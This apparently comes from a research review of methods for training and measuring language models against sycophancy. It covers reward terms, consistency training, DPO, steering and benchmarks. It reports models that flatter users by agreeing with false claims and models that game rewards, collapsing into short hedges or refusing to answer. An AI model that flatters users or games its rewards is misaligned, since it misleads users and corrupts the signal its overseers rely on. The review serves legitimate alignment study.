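A model can meet the standard by giving the user's opinion less weight, which is what the developer wants, or by becoming more confident in its own answers, which is not. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate at which models change their answers depends both on how far a claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's opinion always lowers the log-odds of the neutral answer by 1. An answer that the model held at 55% falls to 31% and probably changes, while one that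 it held at 90% falls only to 77% and probably does not. Training could therefore reduce the number of changed answers by making the model more confident, without reducing the user's influence. The model would then also be harder to move with good evidence.

### Opposed evidence and three levels of pressure

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, designed a reward meant to stop the model from simply becoming stubborn. They want a model to show both pressure independence, which means giving the same answers with and without pressure as long as the evidence stays the same, and evidence responsiveness, which means giving different answers when the evidence is reversed, however hard the user pushes.

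To train for both, they wrote pairs of short texts that support opposite answers to the same question. One question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The first text describes a Finnish pilot in which recipients kept working and felt less stressed, and the second cites a study in which such schemes reduced the labour supply by 10 to 15%. The model answers the question once with each text, without an opinion from the user, which gives two neutral answers. A small natural language inference (NLI) classifier then checks that the two answers conflict. NLI classifiers estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The final dataset has 800 such groups, divided equally between mathematics, physics, general opinion and political science.

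The user then takes the same side at three levels of pressure. At the lowest, the user is a student who feels that basic income would reduce poverty. At the middle level, the user is an economist who has studied welfare for years, and at the highest, a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain and expects the model to agree. Combining the three levels with the two texts gives six prompts per question. The evidence supports the user in half of them and contradicts the user in the rest.

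Mohsin and colleagues count an appeal to the user's credentials, such as "As a doctor, you should agree with me," as pressure, whereas an explanation of how a drug behaves in the body counts as evidence.

### The five reward terms

In the table, $y$ is the model's answer under pressure, $b$ is the neutral answer for the text in the prompt, and $o$ is the user's opinion. The NLI classifier supplies all the probabilities.

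| Term | Formula | Fault it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | $1 - P(b \text{ contradicts } y)$ | Giving in to the user |
| Context fidelity | $P(b \text{ implies } y)$ | Ignoring the evidence |
| Position consistency, only when the evidence contradicts the user | $P(b \text{ implies } y) - P(b \text{ contradicts } y)$ | Taking no side |
| Agreement penalty, subtracted from the total | 1 for hedging phrases, plus $P(o \text{ implies } y)$ | Vague or automatic agreement |
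| Factual correctness, only in mathematics and physics | $P(b \text{ implies } y)$ | Factual errors |

The total is a weighted sum. On opinion and politics, where the factual term doesn't apply, its weight goes to pressure resistance.

The reference $b$ has to change with the evidence. If it were always the answer based on the Finnish pilot, a model that read the critical study and changed its answer would lose reward for contradicting the reference, and training would discourage it from responding to new evidence. A model that reads the critical study is therefore compared with its own neutral answer to that study, and it loses reward only if the student, the economist or the laureate causes its answer to change.

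The factual correctness term has the same formula as context fidelity, and its reference is also the model's own answer. Mohsin and colleagues call the neutral answer verifiable in mathematics and physics, but the formula doesn't use an answer key. Two opposite answers to a factual question can't both be true, so at least one text in each factual pair supports a falsehood, and the reward favours repeating it. As with the misprinted library notice, this may be good practice in reading evidence, but it doesn't measure correctness.

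### How the answers collapsed into hedges

Training started with supervised fine-tuning on the neutral answers and continued with GRPO, using four answers per prompt. In the first version of the GRPO stage, the answers shrank to hedges that averaged under 60 tokens by step 400, while the policy moved far from its starting point. When all four answers are hedges, they score about the same, which leaves GRPO without a useful training signal.

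Mohsin and colleagues attribute the collapse to these equal scores. That explains why the model stayed collapsed, but not why it collapsed in the first place. Pressure resistance is a plausible cause, because it gives the full score to any answer that doesn't contradict the reference, including answers too vague to contradict anything.

To remedy this, they gave no reward to answers of fewer than 60 words and set the KL penalty weight at 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5 in Shapira and colleagues' formula. Under the length rule, a model that repeated its reference exactly in the basic income example would get no reward, because the two neutral answers are 44 and 43 words long. A short "Yes, that's right" to a user who is right would also get no reward.

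### When the evidence supports the user

The agreement penalty applies to agreement with the user's opinion $o$ whichever way the evidence points. If a model reads the Finnish pilot, concludes that basic income works and tells the economist so, it has agreed for a good reason, but the formula still penalizes it. Whether the model loses overall depends on the weights, and the paper gives no values for them. The next table assumes that every weight is 1, the classifier is perfect and the question is factual.

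| Answer | Evidence supports the user | Evidence contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 2 | −2 |
| Rejects the user's opinion | 0 | 4 |
| Vague, with a hedging phrase | 0 | 0 |
| Vague, without one | 1 | 1 |

Supported agreement scores a total of 3 on the pressure resistance, context fidelity and factual correctness terms, minus 1 for the penalty. This is still higher than the score for rejection, and would remain so until the penalty's weight exceeded the combined weight of the three terms.

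A vague answer comes closer to outscoring supported agreement. A noncommittal answer without a recognisable hedging phrase earns the full pressure-resistance score and avoids the penalty, so supported agreement scores higher only if the penalty weighs less than context fidelity and factual correctness combined. Opinion questions have no factual term, so context fidelity alone has to outweigh the penalty. With equal weights, the two answers to an opinion question tie at 2, and a slightly heavier penalty would train the model to be evasive with users whose views the evidence supports.

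In the table, the right verdict also scores only 2 more than the wrong one when the evidence supports the user, but 6 more when it doesn't. By the formula for the bar, a model that is unsure whether the evidence supports the user should agree only if it puts the probability above 75%. GRPO removes much of this imbalance because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. In a group that contains only agreeing and rejecting answers, the size of the gap cancels out, so only its direction matters.

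In practice the penalty probably does less harm than calculated above, because it hardly detects agreement. To validate their measures, Mohsin and colleagues scored made-up answers that always endorsed the user's opinion, and the penalty's formula gave them an average of 0.008. This may be because the classifier tests whether the opinion implies the whole answer, rather than the reverse. An opinion rarely implies an answer that adds anything to it, even "you are absolutely right". The penalty therefore won't punish much correct agreement, but it can't prevent incorrect agreement either. Its main effect is probably on hedging.

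### Results and ablations

Mohsin and colleagues report their own measures for seven models, although the abstract mentions five base models. The easiest measure to interpret is stance consistency, the share of answers given under pressure that don't clearly contradict the neutral answer. Over 714 answers per model, the average rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The models had little room to improve, and the measure counts vague answers as consistent.

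Supervised fine-tuning made Llama-3.1 8B more likely to give in to pressure, and GRPO more than reversed the effect. When the Nobel laureate gave an opinion, the model kept its stance 88.7% of the time before fine-tuning, 74.1% after fine-tuning on good answers to prompts without pressure, and 95.2% after GRPO.

Their other measures are harder to trust:

- The pressure score compares answers under low and high pressure, so a model that gives in completely at both levels looks stable. The made-up sycophantic answers scored 0.075, better than the 0.112 of untrained Llama-3 on factual questions.
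- The paper defines context faithfulness in two ways. In the main text, a higher score means following the evidence, but in an appendix it means ignoring it. Llama-3.1's score doubled from 0.091 to 0.182, which is an improvement only on the first definition.
- All four scores for trained Llama-3.1 are identical on factual and opinion questions, which looks like a copying error.

Mohsin and colleagues removed one term at a time from the reward used to train Llama-3.1, and each removal mostly damaged one measure. Removing the pressure resistance term worsened the pressure score from 0.031 to 0.155, and removing the agreement penalty raised the score for hedging and agreement from zero to 0.287. They conclude that the terms control independent kinds of behaviour. But the measures are close copies of the terms, computed by the same classifier, so the result mainly shows that a model improves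 on what the reward includes. Context fidelity and factual correctness also can't be independent on factual questions, where the two terms use the same formula and differ only in weight.

The results on SycophancyEval, the tests from Sharma and colleagues' study, are better evidence because neither the prompts nor the scoring came from the training setup. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models tested followed it 15.9 to 16.9 percentage points less often after training. Llama-3.1's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The reduction is similar in every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 200 questions per test. The trained models still followed the wrong suggestion 53 to 64% of the time. Even before training, the models rarely changed their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and those rates fell by at most 4.3 points. The trained models also gave less inflated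 feedback on work that users claimed as their own.

These gains can't show that the reward separates correct from incorrect agreement, because every suggested answer was wrong and a model that distrusted all suggestions would do just as well. Training also didn't reduce how often models accepted a user's framing of a situation on ELEPHANT, the advice benchmark. Mohsin and colleagues explain that rejecting a framing requires challenging a premise, which models don't learn by resisting authority. Models trained this way may still accept a false claim hidden in a question.

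### Training a model to repeat its neutral answer

Researchers at Google DeepMind used the same reference without a reward. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, records the model's answer to a plain question, adds a user's opinion to the question, and fine-tunes the model to give the recorded answer anyway. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations before it starts to answer. It minimises

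$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{t,l}(\text{question with opinion}) - h^{\text{start}}_{t,l}(\text{plain question}) \big\|^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $l$, and "start" marks the model before training. The average covers only the text at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

A preliminary test with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain question into the model while it processed the version with the user's opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. This is about as good as possible, since a model that ignored the user completely would score about 87%. The model gets 39% of these questions wrong on its own, so if the user picks one of the three wrong options at random, its answer will match the user's on about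 13% of questions.

The last column below is calculated the same way. The other columns show how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For comparison, the researchers also trained with DPO, using the answer to the plain question as the chosen response and the answer to the question with the user's opinion as the rejected response.

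| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO | If the user had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 97% |

BCT closed between 30% and 45% of the gap to a model without influence from the user. Accuracy on the plain questions changed little, by −1.2 to +1.8 points for BCT and −2.5 to +1.9 points for ACT. The two methods seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the activations for the two versions of a question less alike, even though the answers became more alike.

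DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that Gemini usually ignored the user's suggestion even before training, so in most pairs the rejected answer was as correct as the chosen one. If the researchers kept those pairs, DPO would have trained the model to avoid good answers.

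Accuracy also depends heavily on whose answers the model is trained to match. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. BCT avoids this loss by training a model on its own current answers, but this also means the model can't learn to answer better than it already does. Wei and colleagues had dropped questions that the model got wrong. Consistency training doesn't use labels to filter out such questions, so it enforces consistency on them too.

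The training data have the one-sidedness described earlier, because the user always prefers a wrong option. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also pairs a plain question with a version that promotes a wrong choice. A model that is 90% accurate when it doesn't see the user's opinion would pick the user's option only about 3% of the time, so the rule "never choose what the user suggests" would fit about 97% of the training examples. A developer who has the correct answers could easily add examples in which the user is right, and one who doesn't could get nearly the same effect by having users suggest every option equally often.

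### Models that are already sycophantic

Africa and Mani tried both methods on models they had first made sycophantic with the greatest-common-divisor data. On average, these models confirmed wrong answers 77.6% of the time. ACT raised the rate by 18.8 percentage points and lowered it in two of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points and lowered it in seven of 20, a split compatible with chance.

They attribute the difference from the DeepMind results to the starting models. Ordinary models usually give good answers to plain prompts, so training for consistency reinforces good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic throughout, and the recorded answers were often sycophantic too.

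The general warning is sound, but the explanation doesn't fit the paper's example very well. The plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion, so the model has no opinion to agree with. Its answer could still be wrong, or the method could have damaged the model. The second possibility is serious because a model that has lost most of its knowledge has little ability to correct users. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other consistency methods scored about 52%.

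The methods that kept the models intact give better, though weaker, evidence of entrenchment. None of them uses the neutral answer as a reference. Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points when the most probable of three answers was kept, 7.8 when the model revised its own draft, and 6.0 when it scored its own answers. It fell by an average of 1.7 points when the answer was chosen from those produced by different sampling methods. Results varied widely between runs. In 70-billion-parameter models, where only ten runs were feasible, sycophancy rose by 8.2 points on average but fell in four runs.

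Africa and Mani think sycophantic agreement survives consistency training because it is so uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, whereas models trained to exploit flaws in their tests did so in many different ways. Consistency training usually reduced that exploitation. Africa and Mani advise developers to remove sycophancy before any consistency training and to test for it again afterwards.

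### Users who know better than the model

Even a perfectly honest model gets some questions wrong when it hasn't seen the user's opinion, and rewarding it for repeating those answers preserves the mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly without seeing the user's opinion, and the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. If training removes the user's influence completely, the model will still get the other 30 wrong, even when the user is right.

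| Neutral answer | User | What the reward favours | If users are right 50% of the time | If users are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct agreement | 35 | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | Correct disagreement | 35 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect disagreement | 15 | 27 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect agreement | 15 | 3 |

The model makes 30 mistakes regardless of how reliable its users are. With well-informed users, 27 of these mistakes are contradictions of someone who is right, and the model would have made fewer mistakes by agreeing every time. With less reliable users, half the mistakes are incorrect agreements, which earn full reward because the user shares the model's error. Comparing answers to the two versions of the prompt cannot detect these errors, since the answer is the same in both.

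Mohsin and colleagues' evidence texts help a user who can cite something, because the text changes the reference, but they don't help an economist who is right and cites no document. Pressure independence requires her opinion to have no effect. On the Bayesian account, this is too strict when the user has credible expertise.

Comparing the user's opinion with a stranger's, as Atwell and colleagues do, might fix part of this. A reward built on that comparison would remove only the extra weight an opinion gets for being the user's. It would still carry over the model's false beliefs, and none of the experiments above used it for training.

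## Whether training against incorrect agreement damages correct agreement

Tests of sycophancy usually count how often a model endorses a false claim or drops a correct answer when a user objects. A model that always contradicts the user does neither, so it gets a perfect score. A better score can therefore mean that a model judges claims better, or only that it agrees with users less often. *SWAY* (2026), which introduces its own sycophancy metric, acknowledges that a model that ignored all user input would score well on it without being trustworthy or useful.

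Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained Llama-3.1-70B only to resist persuasion, then challenged its answers to trivia questions. Before this training, a challenge cut accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. Afterwards, a challenge cut accuracy by only 0.4 points, but accuracy before the challenge had fallen to 43.9% because in some training runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

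Sycophancy scores can also penalise a model for correctly changing its position. SYCON Bench counts how often a model changes its position over five rounds of scripted pushback. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied it to scenarios in which the model should change its position, 14 of the 25 changes it counted were correct.

### The minimum test

A test needs to measure at least how often a model agrees with false claims, how often it agrees with true claims, and how it responds to pressure and to evidence. The table shows how four hypothetical models would score on two-option questions, assuming the one that ignores users gets 70% right.

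| Model | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Drops right answers under pressure | Corrects wrong answers given evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts every user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agrees with every user | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores users | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges perfectly | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A benchmark that measures only agreement with false claims and yielding to pressure can't distinguish a model that contradicts everyone from one that judges perfectly. Measuring only a model's willingness to change its answer is also insufficient. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measured robustness to pressure and selective correction separately, and found that a model willing to update doesn't necessarily update selectively.

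*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fuller test, CoPE-Bench, with six versions of each question. One is neutral, two have the user endorse either the right answer or a wrong one, and two include a text that supports either the right answer or a different one. In the last, the user insists on one wrong answer and a text supports a different wrong answer, so the reply shows whether the model kept its original answer, switched to the user's or switched to the text's. The benchmark excludes questions the model initially got wrong, and it counts following the text as success even when the text's claim is false. It therefore measures whether models follow documents over users, not whether their final answers are correct.

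Training against sycophancy might stop a model from confirming claims it would already get right, or from accepting correct information from better-informed users. Most of the evidence is about the second risk.

### Less pressure, less evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, defined two rates:

$$R_{\text{yield}} = P(\text{second answer wrong} \mid \text{first right, pressure})$$

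$$R_{\text{update}} = P(\text{second answer right} \mid \text{first wrong, evidence})$$

The first rate, unsupported yielding, is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user names a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. Rational updating is how often the model corrects a wrong answer after reading a note that supports the right one. Ma and colleagues presented the note either as a reference or as the user's opinion.

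They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and math word problems (AQuA). Before any intervention, average yielding ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, and average updating ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%. Every model, even those that gave in easily to unsupported pressure, updated on good evidence 7 to 15 points less often when the note came as the user's own view.

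Ma and colleagues then used DPO on pairs made from each model's own earlier behaviour. One set of pairs favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, another favoured accepting evidence, and a joint set combined them. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
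| TruthfulQA | Against pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The worst damage was on EX-FEVER. On a separate set of questions from that dataset, the original model had yielded to 91.2% of unsupported objections and accepted 79.9% of reference notes. If the test questions were similar, the trained model still yielded to about 58% of unsupported objections but accepted only about 26% of reference notes. Its accuracy without feedback also fell by 7.1 points. Measuring only how often the model yielded would have shown a large improvement.

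The damage isn't inevitable, since on PopQA the same training reduced yielding and increased updating. On EX-FEVER, joint training kept four fifths of the reduction in yielding and removed the loss of updating, but on AQuA it increased yielding.

Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one measure of updating got worse in nine of those 12. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterward. When Ma and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, yielding fell in 13 combinations, and at least one measure of updating got worse in nine of them.

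Joint training left a trade-off in seven of the 16 combinations, but the rule for counting one is strict. On EX-FEVER, Gemma-3-4B's rate of yielding to pressure fell by 15.4 points and its rate of updating on users' notes rose by 4.9, but the combination counts as a trade-off because updating on reference notes fell by half a point. The training sets were also small, with 336 pairs about pressure and 875 about evidence for Llama-3.1.

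In this experiment, the evidence always supported the correct answer and the pressure always favored a wrong one. A model could therefore do well by trusting notes and distrusting unsupported opinions, without judging whether either was true. Ma and colleagues also did not test a condition in which the user stated the right answer without evidence.

### Training in both directions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used data in which the source of a claim doesn't reveal whether it is right. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate trivia questions with known answers. The debaters argued from logic, emotion or credibility, and had instructions to be either receptive or resistant. At each turn the researchers generated several replies, so that every debate branched into a tree, and scored each reply $y$ by

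$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \text{ following } y} s(y')$$

In persuasion-balanced training, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave each reply in a debate a point if its answer was right, then added the scores of the replies that followed it. A reply like "I disagree" could therefore score well without giving an answer, if it led the debate to the right one. They compared two replies to the same message and used the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer in a preference pair. The chosen reply resisted persuasion in some pairs and accepted it in others. Resistance was more common, so they discarded some of those pairs to balance the two, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

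In half of the test dialogues, the model had a right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one, and in the other half it was the reverse.

| Model | Training | Right when it should resist | Right when it should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
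| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training Mistral only to resist persuasion raised its resistance score by 39 points but lowered its acceptance score by 43. Balanced training improved both scores for both Llama models, while for Mistral it raised resistance by 28 points and lowered acceptance by 6. Balanced training produces a little less resistance than resistance-only training. On a separate test of persuasion towards misinformation, the 70-billion-parameter model adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time without training, 22.7% with balanced training and 15.1% with resistance-only training, although the last figure varied a lot between runs.

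Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested which features of a dialogue predicted whether the trained Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one together predicted about 96% of its decisions, while how confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to choose the more plausible answer. This rule is sensible for trivia, where a model often recognises an answer it failed to produce, but it does little for a user whose correct answer the model assigns a low probability.

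### Users who offer the right answer without evidence

Many users who are right can't cite anything to support their answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, which introduces a method called SMART, tested this case on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure". The table lists how often the models accepted the correct answer, alongside their accuracy when the user makes a false claim. The results are in the order Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

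| Method | Accepts the right suggestion | Accuracy when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 75.2 / 60.9 / 73.3% | 4.2 / 9.3 / 7.5% |
| Supervised training against sycophancy | 35.2 / 27.4 / 46.7% | 20.1 / 23.8 / 21.6% |
| GRPO | 47.8 / 35.9 / 50.2% | 28.0 / 31.4 / 37.0% |
| SMART | 72.1 / 64.8 / 79.6% | 48.4 / 42.6 / 50.3% |

After supervised training, the models accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections. The size of the loss is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include untreated models. The nearest substitute is step-by-step prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights. Acceptance after supervised training was 27 to 40 points lower than with step-by-step prompting.

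The supervised method, designed by Wei and colleagues, uses training data in which users' opinions carry no information about the truth. A model that learns this perfectly will also ignore correct suggestions, so the low acceptance rates are an expected result of training on this data and don't indicate that the training went wrong.

SMART did better on both tests. It starts with a tree search over possible lines of reasoning, which branches more where the model is less certain how to continue. Each step earns a progress reward equal to the uncertainty it removes:

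$$r_t = H(Y^* \mid z_{t-1}) - H(Y^* \mid z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the conversation and reasoning up to step $t$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities over answers are. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. A step that shifts them to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits and receives a reward of 0.53. A step that restates the user's claim without changing the probabilities receives zero. Becoming sure of a wrong answer also lowers entropy, so SMART adds a reward for a correct final answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the sum of the two rewards.

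The researchers attribute the improvement to the quality of the reasoning. GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, did much worse on both tests. Supervised training on SMART's own reasoning paths also did much worse when users made false claims, but the researchers didn't test it on correct suggestions, so it's unclear which part of SMART preserved the model's acceptance of them. SMART also needs training questions with known answers.

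Rejecting a valid suggestion does less harm when the model can solve the problem itself, which it had already tried and failed to do in SMART's test. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 500 mathematics problems, each once with a wrong hint and once with a valid one. Four self-correction methods accepted every valid hint but followed about 8 to 11% of the wrong ones. A method that checked the reasoning process followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the valid ones. When the model rejected a valid hint, it worked out the problem itself, which mostly used more text without lowering accuracy.

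### Confirming what the model already knows

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether reducing sycophancy makes a model deny familiar truths. Llama-3-8B responded to users on both sides of 25 topics, such as one user who thought the Earth was flat and another who thought it was round. The prompt described the model as a friend having a casual conversation. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed an average of 93.2% of the time with whichever side the user took. On established facts, it agreed with fewer than 6% of false statements.

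Buchan steered the model towards disagreement, using the average difference between its activations when disagreeing and when agreeing. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 88.9%. Agreement with true statements that started at a similar level (95.7%) fell by 14.3%, and agreement across all the established facts fell by 20%. The model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round. A test using only false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

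With a neutral prompt in place of the casual one, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time before any steering. Steering at half the strength still cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. A developer who applied this intervention everywhere would therefore do the most harm in conversations where there was little sycophancy to correct.

The model's activations before sycophantic agreement and before agreement with a fact lay in largely separate subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. This isn't surprising, because Buchan computed that direction from agreement of every kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind, and their steering was more selective. The selectivity of steering, much like that of training, seems to depend on the examples used.

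Buchan's evidence comes from a case study of one small model. It can't show what a training reward would do, because steering changes activations rather than weights. Most of the sycophantic topics have no true answer, so the 88.9% figure doesn't measure a reduction in agreement with falsehoods.

### Shared components and short replies

If yielding to pressure and updating on evidence used the same parts of a model, no training data could fully separate them. Ma and colleagues looked for shared parts by estimating how much each neuron's response to the user's second message shifted the model between the right answer and a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons for yielding were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model, while chance would produce almost no overlap. The average changes in activations for yielding and updating also pointed in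 similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ma and colleagues compared both behaviours with a conversation with no second message. Neurons that respond to any follow-up, or that help write any answer, would therefore appear on both lists. Copying the most influential components' activations into a conversation without feedback reproduced much of each effect, but as they point out, this confirms only that the components matter for each behaviour separately.

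In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.785 between a direction for abandoning right answers and one for correcting wrong ones. Lee withdrew the measurement because the same calculation with shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues' directions are different, but their similarities would also need to be checked against shuffled labels.

As a better test than the cosine, Lee trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the model had only 96 or 256 tokens for its reply, the classifier's score improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone. With 1,024 tokens, the score added nothing to those predictions. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right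 ones seem to have a common cause mainly when the model has to answer before it has finished reasoning.

Reply length also changes how harmful pushback looks. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, the net change is

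$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

so pushback helps when $a < c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B that limit is 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones, and its initial accuracy was 66%. A developer who tested only short replies might train away a habit that helps the model. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all of them faced the same challenge, so the exact limits won't carry over to other settings.

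### Whether the trade-off is inherent

One-sided data seems to cause most of the severe damage. The rest comes from the models' limited ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, which balanced data can improve but not perfect.

Suppose a model scores how likely a proposed answer is to be right and switches to that answer when the score passes a threshold. Suppose its scores for right and wrong proposals follow two bell curves of equal width. If the curves' centres are one standard deviation apart, a model strict enough to accept only 5% of wrong proposals will accept just 26% of right ones. With the same 5% limit, it will accept 64% of right proposals at two standard deviations and 91% at three. A stricter threshold always makes the model reject more good corrections, but how many more depends on how well its scores separate right proposals from wrong ones.

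Training on resistance alone rewards a stricter threshold for agreement, even if the model gets no better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. Mistral gained 39 points and lost 43, which is consistent with this. Balanced data penalise a fixed shift in either direction, so the model has to learn to tell the claims apart. Both Llama models improved in both directions, which is the best evidence that the trade-off isn't fixed.

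Simple remedies mostly seem to make current models less likely to adopt suggestions in general, including correct ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models adopted fewer of the user's answers, but also fewer from sources described as reliable, even on questions where the suggestion was right and the model had been wrong. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87, and a similar test on two open models gave 0.90. These correlations don't show that the reductions were equal in size, and the experiment didn't include training the models on balanced examples.

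He and colleagues got both improvements without any training. They asked the model to quote the parts of a prompt that contained user pressure and those that contained relevant information, then lowered its attention to the first and raised its attention to the second. When a user and a text supported different answers, Qwen3.5-9B went from following the text 44.0% of the time to 58.2%, and from following the user 22.5% of the time to 5.5%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the same changes were applied to randomly chosen words. But the method treats every unsupported opinion as pressure, and the test covered only questions the model could already answer, so the test can't show what happens when the user is right and the model is wrong.

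Lee's steering experiment suggests that the benefit of steering depends heavily on knowing whether the model's first answer was right. In Qwen3-4B, with answers read before any reasoning, steering towards keeping the first answer reduced abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, which left accuracy unchanged. Lee then steered this way only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right, and in some versions steered the opposite way in the remaining cases. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the same intervention used perfect knowledge of which first answers were right.

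## How to judge agreement when there is no answer key

A user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday, so I'm not inviting her to my wedding. I'm right, aren't I?" This question has no answer key, and two sensible friends might answer it differently. Most of the rewards and tests described so far depend on knowing which claims are true, but people also ask chatbots for advice, moral support and opinions on their writing. A reward model still has to score "Yes, she had it coming" against "I'd talk to her before deciding." If annotators can judge only by which reply they like better, the reward model again rewards agreement regardless of whether it is warranted.

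Annotators and developers can still use weaker standards. An annotator can check whether the facts in the conversation support the model's verdict, or compare the verdict with what people outside the quarrel think. A developer can also rewrite the prompt so that the sister tells the story, and see whether the model changes sides. How much these checks can establish depends on the kind of claim.

| What the user wants agreement on | What correct agreement can still mean | What stays open |
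|---|---|---|
| Advice ("I should quit my job") | The facts support the step, and a user with the same facts who leaned towards staying would get the same advice | How much risk this user should accept |
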